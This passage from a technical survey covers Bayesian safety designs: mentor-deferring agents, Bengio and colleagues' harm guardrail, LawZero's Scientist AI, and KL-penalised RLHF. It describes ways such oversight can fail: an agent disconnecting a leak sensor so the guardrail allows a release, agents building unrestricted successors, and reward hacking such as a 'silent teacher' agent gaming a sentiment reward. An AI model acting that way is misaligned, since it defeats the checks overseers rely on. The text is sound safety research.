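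They also leave open the problem that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. If "a successor is running" were a simple enough event, the theorem would rule out the agent being the first to cause it. But an agent can copy itself in many ways, and it is not obvious that a short program could recognise them all.

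### When the prior is only approximate

Neither agent is practical. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with very simple model classes, and the agent in Golden Handcuffs is incomputable because it uses a full universal prior. A real system would need an approximation, perhaps a neural network trained to predict what happens next.

In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) worked out when such an approximation hands over to the mentor at the same moments as the ideal agent, in a simplified setting with a fixed number of steps. If the approximate probability of any event differs from the ideal one by at most b, the estimated value can be off by up to (L + 1) × b, plus any planning error. The two agents are guaranteed to make the same decision only if the ideal value is further than this total from the threshold.

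If L is one million and b is 0.001, the possible error is about 1,000, even though the threshold is −1 and no plan is worth more than 1. A cautious designer could make the agent hand over to the mentor whenever its estimate is within the possible error of the threshold, but then the agent would never act on its own unless b were below about two in a million. Suwandi adds that a larger L doesn't necessarily make a real agent less safe, because it also changes the values and the agent's choices.

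The approximation is also likely to be worst where the design relies on it most. If only one training run in 10,000 reaches a situation, the error there can be up to 10,000 times the training average, which makes the limit on b up to 100 times as large. There is no limit on b in situations that never occurred in training, which are where the agent most needs to recognize that it should ask the mentor.

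An approximate agent can fail even if it hands over to the mentor at the right moments. Suwandi describes two equally likely worlds. In the first, the left action gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, and in the second the rewards are swapped. The ideal agent breaks the tie by going left, while the approximate agent slightly overestimates the reward for going right and does so. Both expect a reward of about one half, so neither asks for help. In the first world, the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate one always fails, however small its prediction error. This doesn't contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorems, which concern the ideal agent, but an approximate version would need a separate guarantee for the actions it takes between handovers.

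### Asking for help without a prior

Some researchers use a mentor without a prior. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that measures how far its current situation is from those it has seen before. It mostly acts alone in familiar situations and asks a mentor in unfamiliar ones. They prove that, over time, the share of steps in which the agent asks for help approaches zero and the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

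Plaut and colleagues use a stricter comparison than the one for Golden Handcuffs. They start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each follow its own path, so an agent that ruins its prospects at the start is penalised for everything it loses afterwards. The Golden Handcuffs comparison, like the guarantees for Thompson sampling, does not count those later losses.

An earlier Bayesian design by Kosoy also had a guarantee of this stricter kind, and its agent could outperform a mentor who was always safe but only sometimes right. Plaut and colleagues point out that the design needed a finite number of states and hypotheses.

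Without a prior, the agent relies on the measure of distance between situations. The theorem assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is a good guide to nearby ones and a worse guide to distant ones. If the measure places a harmless pill next to a poisonous one of the same colour, the agent may not ask the mentor about the poisonous one. Learning also slows down sharply as situations become more complicated. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when one number describes a situation, and about four million times as many when ten numbers are needed.

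## The Bayesian guardrail: bounding harm under an unknown true theory

A pessimistic agent chooses its own actions cautiously, while a guardrail checks the actions that another agent proposes and blocks the ones that look too dangerous. In their 2024 paper on a Bayesian oracle, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the true probability of harm, which is unknown. The bound holds with high probability, provided that a setting called α is small enough compared with the prior probability of the true theory. But the designer doesn't know that prior probability, and a very small α makes the guardrail block almost everything.

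### Averaging the theories or taking the worst

The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, which can be any yes-or-no event the designers want to prevent. Suppose an agent wants to fly a drone along a new route, and three theories remain (the numbers are invented):

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
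|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |

The last column adds up to 0.87%, the average probability of harm. If the designers allow anything under 1%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the drone fly. But if theory C is true, the flight has a 60% chance of causing harm.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong when that person is outvoted. Following the most worried member would always be safe, but with enough members, someone will object to every action. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to consider.

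### Independent data

When observations are independent, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, then uses that theory's harm probability. In the drone example, it picks theory C, which gives a harm probability of 60%, so it blocks the flight.

The rule works once the true theory has the highest posterior. Any other theory then needs a higher harm probability to match the true theory's product of posterior and harm probability, so the reported harm probability is never below the true one. With independent data, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior if its prior is above zero.

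The rule can fail badly before the true theory has the highest posterior. If theory C were true but had a posterior of only 0.1%, multiplying that by its 60% harm probability would give 0.06%. The guardrail would pick theory B instead and report a harm probability of 2%. The proof doesn't give a time by which the true theory will have the highest posterior, so a designer can't tell whether the bound already applies.

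### A floor under the true theory

For data that aren't independent, Bengio and colleagues rely on the lower bound from the first section. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose the true theory and one rival start at 50% each, so W is 2. The next observation is either 0 or 1. The true theory gives each a probability of 50%, while the rival gives 1 a probability of 90%. Observing 1 raises W to 2.8, and observing 0 lowers it to 1.2. Since the two are equally likely, the expected value of W is still 2. In general, the expected value of W never rises.

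Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and make money on average, so the chance must be at most 1%. W rises a hundredfold only if the posterior of the true theory falls to a hundredth of its prior, which gives the floor for δ = 1%.

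No higher floor on the true theory's posterior holds in general. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of 1%, a rival assigns it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory started with a small prior, there is a 1% chance that its posterior drops to about a hundredth of that prior and stays there.

The simplest way to use the floor is to divide the highest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior. The resulting bound is valid but often useless. In the drone example the highest product is 0.6%, so with δ at 1% and a prior of 10%, the bound on the probability of harm is 600%.

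Bengio and colleagues therefore also give a better rule. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the total for that theory and those ranked above it. It reports the highest harm probability among the theories kept. For the drone, the shares are 100% for A, 9.1% for B and 1% for C. With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps A and B and reports 2%. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all three and reports 60%.

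A theory with a posterior of at least α always stays in the set, because the combined posterior is never more than one. The floor keeps the true theory above that level if

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

With probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action the agent might propose.

### What the condition asks of the designer

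With δ = 0.01, a setting of α = 0.001 is covered only if the true theory had a prior probability above 0.1. Few designers could expect that of a complete theory of the world. The required α falls in proportion to the prior:

| Prior probability of the true theory | α must be below (for δ = 1%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00000001 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (a 100-bit program) | about 8 × 10⁻³³ |

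A designer who doesn't know which theory is true can only guess at its prior. If the guess is too high, the guarantee is weaker than intended. At α = 0.001, the guarantee is about 90% instead of 99% if the true theory has a prior of 1%, and there is no guarantee if its prior is 0.1% or less. If its prior is zero, no value of α gives a guarantee.

Lowering α restores the protection but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and the data have raised its posterior close to one. Another theory agrees with it about all the data so far but uses 20 more bits to specify that the next action will cause a disaster. That theory has about a millionth of the true theory's posterior, far above the α in the last row of the table, so the guardrail keeps it and blocks the action. The guardrail would block almost any action with a short description for the same reason.

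Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the designers knew that the true theory's posterior had reached one half, they could apply the theorem from then on with α just under 0.005, which would remove the false alarm from the set. But a high posterior doesn't prove that a theory is true, and the true theory's posterior may never reach one half.

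The guardrail is also difficult to compute. It can estimate an average by sampling theories from the posterior, but to find every theory in the set, including improbable ones that predict harm, it has to search. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do this, and warn that the agent might learn to exploit the networks' errors. They also hope to find bounds for partial theories, such as people's accounts of what could go wrong, so that the prior wouldn't have to contain one complete and correct model.

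### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms had a random subset of ten features, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, and each reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

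The agent knew the features but not the hidden vector, and started with a uniform prior over all 1,024 possible vectors. (There could be fewer distinct theories, since two vectors that differed only in a feature no arm had would predict the same rewards.) The agent preferred arms with a higher expected reward but chose with some randomness.

If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward that the best arm could be expected to have, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. This was meant to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and an episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several limits on the probability of harm:

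| Guardrail | Harm probability it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | the true one | almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Average | the average over the posterior | no deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at loose ones |
| Highest product | that of the theory picked by the rule for independent data | very cautious, like a low α |
| Set of theories | the highest in the set that α defines | depended strongly on α |

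When α was close to 1, the last guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. Taking more risk earned the agent more reward at tighter limits, but at a limit of 10%, early deaths began to reduce the reward. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at loose limits. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

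With a limit of 10%, even the cheating guardrail let many agents die, because small risks add up over many actions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 93%. The theorem bounds the risk of each action, so a designer has to take the number of actions into account when setting the limit.

The agent's prior was correct in this experiment because the simulation drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution. The agent also knew how rewards depended on the vector. With a correct prior, the average is already the right probability of harm given the data. The set of theories is meant to protect against a prior that gives the truth too little weight, and the experiment did not test that case.

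If the designer had changed the prior slightly, by wrongly assuming that at most five features yield reward, the prior would have excluded the true vector in 38% of episodes. The guardrail would then have tended to underestimate the danger of arms with many features, and no α could have restored the guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the set's harm estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. Each vector had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 99% guarantee needed an α below about 0.00001, and the theorem gave no guarantee above roughly 0.001. At these larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But a large α usually led to an underestimate for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, so most of the overestimates were for safer arms, where they mattered less.

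### Harm that nobody records

The guardrail learns about harm from data that a person or system has to record. As the first section explained, as long as the recording is accurate, no data can change the odds between a theory about whether harm has occurred and one about whether harm has been recorded.

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant where a sensor reports leaks, and the prior makes the "recorded" theory 1,000 times as probable as the "occurred" theory. This could happen if a sensor reading takes ten fewer bits to describe than a leak. After ten years of accurate readings, the odds are still 1,000 to 1. Then the agent proposes to disconnect the sensor and release some gas. The probability of harm is 100% under the "occurred" theory and zero under the "recorded" theory. The average, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the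 release.

A guardrail that uses the highest harm estimate from a set of theories with α = 0.0005 would keep both theories and block the release. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches zero, the probability that the set contains both theories approaches one for as long as the recording works. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the "occurred" theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

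If the agent releases gas and the sensor doesn't report it, the missing report counts as evidence against the "occurred" theory. If that theory gave a reported leak a 99% probability, its odds would fall by a factor of 100, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The theory would then drop out of the set, and the guardrail would allow the next release.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The guardrail belongs to a wider research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems from three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy meets the specification. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the world model is the posterior over theories, the specification is the harm variable, and the verifier compares the bound on harm with a limit.

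Critics doubt that anyone can build these parts for a system that deals with people. The forum post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who question how much formal verification can do for AI safety. A critic in the comments asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model certain to include everything people might do. Another comment calls the hope of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible" and adds that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

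Martinez Suñe replies to a related criticism, that supporters of the approach promise a failure rate of zero. He argues that the specification can itself contain probabilities and that the aim is a quantifiable bound on harm. This also answers the point about monitoring, since monitoring is still very useful when a guarantee can fail 1% of the time.

A Bayesian guardrail can spread probability over many models of human behavior, so it doesn't need one model that covers everything people might do. But the true theory still has to be among them, with a prior well above α. For harms that work through persuasion or dependence, that theory has to describe how people react.

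### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a system that could serve as such a guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the plan for this system, Scientist AI, which would make predictions about the world without having goals. Its two parts, a model of the world and a machine that draws inferences from that model, would ideally both be Bayesian.

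*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes the design as a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that assigns them probabilities. Before training, every claim in the data is attributed to its source. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this, and whether the Earth is flat becomes a separate question for the estimator to answer. Many flat-Earth posts would then teach the estimator about the people who write them.

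This also helps with unrecorded harm, since the system has separate statements for "the sensor reported no leak" and "there was no leak". But its evidence about leaks consists of reports, and the weight it gives them depends partly on the prior. Fornasiere and colleagues add that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and doesn't seek an experiment to decide between them. The prior then determines the average for as long as they fit equally well.

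The work is at an early stage. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that approaches like this one differ greatly from how developers train leading models. In a 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the method would work in practice or arrive in time to matter. Bengio answers that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try. He wants to improve existing guardrails first, then build a safe agent by using the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time and now reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

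### The 2026 safety case and its prior

In July 2026, LawZero published its argument that training would be unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues require a prior that gives every causal model some probability. They want it to be broad and neutral, and suggest favouring models with short descriptions, but don't settle on a particular prior. Neutral here means that a hypothesis should gain or lose weight only through how well it explains the data, regardless of what would happen if people used the resulting predictor. Their argument doesn't cover cases where someone designs the prior or selects the data to steer the predictor towards harm.

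Bengio and colleagues' definition of a predictor without goals also depends on the prior. If the prior treats two futures as mirror images, a predictor that meets the definition has to treat them alike. In one of their examples, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecast influences each move. Such a predictor can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 on the right comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the left. It could still steer the counter to 0. This symmetry relies on a prior that treats mirror-image forecasts as equally likely, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the ideal posterior satisfies will depend on the prior.

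Their main theorem is a product of two quantities:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but couldn't establish on their own that it is right.

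Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example of a mental-health chatbot, serious harm would require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If one mistaken belief caused all the errors, the share could be as high as 1%.

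They reply that such a belief would contradict the predictor's answers to many related questions, so training would penalise it. This argument holds when the predictor departs from the ideal posterior. But if a bad prior gives the ideal posterior the same mistaken belief, training pushes the predictor towards that belief, and the theorem doesn't count the resulting danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, states that the case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

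The guardrail in the safety case is also less protective against a bad prior than the 2024 version. It averages over the posterior to compare the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose silence has a 0.1% chance of leading to harm, and answering raises this to 50% under one theory and changes nothing under the others. If that theory has a posterior of 1%, answering makes the odds of harm about six times as high, and a guardrail that blocks anything more than a doubling will block the answer. If its posterior is 0.01%, the odds rise by only 5% and the guardrail allows the answer. The 2024 guardrail would report 50% in both cases if α were below 0.0001.

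The two versions also differ if the prior favours hypotheses with manipulators, as in Christiano's argument. Bengio and colleagues argue in the safety case that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious. They say that if such a model became dominant, people could discover it by asking for explanations, and its predictions of the agents' harmful acts would make the guardrail more cautious. This is a good answer when the agents live in the world the model describes. But Christiano's manipulators choose what their hypothesis predicts, so they could make it predict that a harmful action is safe. If that hypothesis dominated the posterior, the average estimate of harm would be low too.

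Under the 2024 rule, manipulators could cause false alarms but couldn't hide a danger that the true theory predicts, as long as that theory stayed in the set. In the earlier example, their hypothesis had nine trillion times the weight of the direct one, so α would have to be below about one in nine trillion to keep the direct one in the set. A guardrail that cautious would probably approve very little.

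## Pretrained models as priors

Today's language models get their prior from data, whereas the guardrail and most of the agents discussed before it need one that somebody writes down. During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large amount of text. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible text, and this distribution serves as the prior for later training.

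### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. If they maximised the score alone, the language model would eventually produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

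Developers prevent it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ pretrained model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence introduced in the first section. KL(A ‖ B) is large if A often does things that B hardly ever does. The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given divergence.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Let p(x) be the pretrained model's probability for a text x, and r(x) the reward. Define

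q*(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(q*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective for any new model q, the terms in p cancel and leave

objective = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent that passes through a sequence of states.

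The formula for q* is Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Suppose a pretrained model answers complaints politely 10% of the time and rudely 90% of the time, and a polite reply earns 1 point more reward than a rude one. With β at 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of a polite reply by e², or about 7.4, and the tuned model answers politely 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the tuned model is almost always polite. A reply with zero probability under the pretrained model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

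The analogy is limited because the evidence in this update is an assumption, rather than an observation, that the output is good according to the reward model. A mistake in the reward model is therefore an error in the likelihood, and further training on the same reward doesn't correct it. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

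### Close to the imitator, far from people

The penalty measures an agent's distance from a model of the people who wrote the training text. This is a weaker safeguard than keeping the agent close to their actual behaviour, which should rule out anything disastrous that they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the model is a Bayesian imitator, an agent can stay close to it and still behave as no human would.

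Suppose an employee would never delete the company's backups. An imitator trained on the employee's past actions has too little data to rule out deletion, and in an unfamiliar situation it gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. The employee's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so training barely penalises the error. An agent that always deletes the backups has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the employee. If deletion earns a high reward, reinforcement learning will push the agent towards such gaps.

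Cohen and colleagues' main theorem puts a limit on how many bits an agent needs to exploit such a gap. It assumes that the imitator uses a universal prior over possible human policies. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, U the agent's utility function, and v any value below the best the agent could achieve. Then some policy is worth more than v and satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × P(history)) + d bits

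Here K is program length, P(history) is the probability the imitator assigns to everything so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for planning and for Bayes' rule. The third term provides a number that the planning program uses to determine when to stop searching. Since v can vary, one can often choose a v that makes this number short, though doing so may reduce the reward.

The proof uses twins like those that made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cautious, but here they allow the agent to act. For every program that might describe the human, the prior also contains a program that behaves identically until E and then switches to maximising U. As before, the twins keep their share of the posterior until E. If the extra code takes 100 bits, that share is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and an agent that follows the reward-maximising plan is at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, from the imitator.

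A limit of 69 nats is harder to enforce than it may sound, because it covers the agent's whole remaining life. Over a million tokens, it averages 0.00007 nats per token. The agent can also copy the imitator exactly until something new happens, which uses none of the 69 nats, and then use them all.

More training data hardly helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because simple events become less likely to be new as data accumulates. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

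The theorem doesn't show that the resulting policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for that separately, on the grounds that a capable agent could permanently get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward and preventing people from interfering. The theorem also depends on a broad prior. A prior limited to policies that people might really follow would exclude the twins, but someone would have to specify those policies and could mistakenly exclude the true one too.

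Replacing the KL penalty with total variation distance, which measures the difference in probabilities directly, makes matters worse. Only reward-maximising actions then become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. A KL limit at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the base policy never takes it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

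The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a policy network that limited the total divergence from the base model in each episode to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

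With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After both sides had been silent a few times, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into each episode. With 10 nats, it could only partly establish the pattern.

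The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Doubling the episode length with the same budget halved the average divergence per token. But silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Developers who monitor only the average per token could miss this.

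A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model of people, as the theory predicts. Their estimate is an informed guess, since nobody counted such conversations. The experiment also left one step of the theory untested. The theorem relies on reward-maximising plans having short descriptions. Silence has a short description, but not because it maximises reward.

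### An imitator that may decline to act

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a posterior over models of the human and selects the plausible ones by the same α rule as the 2024 guardrail. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to act.

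Suppose two models of the employee remain. One assigns a 70% chance to the employee archiving a file and 30% to leaving it alone. The other assigns 50% to archiving it, 45% to leaving it alone, and 5% to deleting it. The imitator archives the file with probability 50%, leaves it alone with probability 30%, never deletes it, and asks the employee the other 20% of the time.

As long as the true policy is among the selected models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the human. If the human would never take an action, such as deleting backups, no agent with a finite budget can take it. The budget still matters for actions that people take very rarely, because 10 nats are enough to raise an action's probability from 1 in 22,000 to nearly 1.

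As with the guardrail, the designer has to set α low enough without knowing the prior weight of the true policy, which may be zero. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly, and leave approximate matches to later research.

The imitator was tested on imitating a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible policies, and clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients made requests in about three-eighths of the steps, so the human handled roughly 4% of requests.

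The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. With a uniform prior, this bound would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the travel agent. If the designer lowers α in proportion to the prior weight of the truth, a prior weight ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times larger. The simulation suggests that an imitator can do much better than the bound in a small, well-specified problem, but nobody has found a practical way to run one on the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but they would not rely on it where a catastrophe is possible without strong reasons to think it covered every important part of the posterior.

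In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the paper's plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that rewards extend to new situations no better than examples of normal behaviour do. The first disagreed, arguing that someone can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if no person would have taken the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

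### The prior of an untrained network

Pretraining is itself a kind of update, so it must start from some prior. One way to define that prior is to set a network's weights at random many times and let each function's probability be how often the network computes it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured these probabilities for small networks that take seven bits and return one. Such networks have 128 possible inputs, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million random sets of weights and estimated each function's complexity by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of outputs.

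Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability but doubled the number of functions, so the two effects cancelled and the networks were about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With a slightly weaker bias, in which each extra bit divided a function's probability by 2^0.9 (about 1.87) instead of 2, functions with 120 bits of complexity would together be about 1,000 times as probable as functions with 20 bits.

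Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in one type of network by starting it with larger random weights. They trained both versions on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such training data, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The networks with the strong bias did well on simple targets, while those with the weaker bias did much worse. Neither did well on very complex targets. Multiplying the measured prior by an estimated likelihood also predicted the complexity of the learned functions quite accurately. Networks trained to classify images of digits and everyday objects showed similar patterns.

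These were small, fully connected networks, and Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases that the training method adds. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also seem to favour simple functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) summarises studies in which transformers favoured simple functions more strongly than an older design did, and learned them first. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes datasets on which this bias is so strong that transformers fail to learn from noisy examples. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the bias largely to design choices, so it isn't a fixed property of neural networks. The most important choice is the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input.

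### What theorems about universal priors would need

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* cites Mingard and colleagues to support treating AIXI as an idealised model of large networks. Sterkenburg thinks the networks' bias is worth studying, but that calling it a stand-in for the universal prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". One reason for doubt is that the functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiment had only 128 outputs each. Changing the programming language can alter program lengths by more than 128 bits, so program length alone could hardly rank these functions.

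A second difficulty is that the general result behind the halving sets an upper limit on how probable a complex function can be. The theorems about twins need a lower limit, because they require that adding "if E happens, do this instead" to any hypothesis reduces its weight by no more than a fixed factor. A network could strongly favour simple functions and still give almost no weight to some of these combinations. The silent teacher is evidence that a real model keeps some probability on at least one simple, inhuman pattern, but the protection in Golden Handcuffs would require the model to do so for every simple pattern.

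The network must also be able to represent the programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that letting a transformer write out intermediate steps brings it closer to a universal machine, and calls for research into whether successful designs have a nearly universal bias before they see any data. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) warns that there is no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction, and that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't automatically apply to transformers.

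Training on suitable data could bring a network close to a universal predictor, but only on average. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a small approximation error causes a small average loss over environments drawn from the training prior. In an environment with a low prior probability, the loss can be much larger. Suwandi found the same problem in approximate versions of Golden Handcuffs. It also affects the argument that the universal prior is malign, so neither that argument nor the safety guarantees transfer to trained networks without further proof.

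### Uncertain reward models

The likelihood in RLHF comes from the reward model, usually a single network that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores for replies that people don't value, as decision-making with a misspecified model. A common remedy is to train several reward models and trust them less where they disagree. Another is to put a Bayesian posterior on the last layer of one reward model, which gives a mean and a variance for every reply.

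Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, worked out how such uncertainty should enter the objective. If the reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², averaging the likelihood e^(r/β) over it gives the same result as a certain reward of

μ + σ² / (2β)

So the standard Bayesian calculation favours replies whose reward is uncertain. With β at 0.1, a reply with a mean reward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3 is scored as 1.35, which beats a reply whose reward is known to be 1. The exponential gives the most weight to very high possible rewards, where a reward model's errors also do the most damage.

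To get caution, Hahami and colleagues let an imaginary adversary change the distribution of rewards, at a price proportional to the KL divergence from the original. This reverses the sign, and the uncertain reply counts as μ − σ²/(2β), or 0.45. For other distributions, the cautious reward is −β log E[e^(−r/β)]. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply 1 point and two give it 0:

| β | Cautious reward |
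|---|---|
| very large | 0.80 (the average) |
| 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| close to 0 | 0 (the lowest score) |

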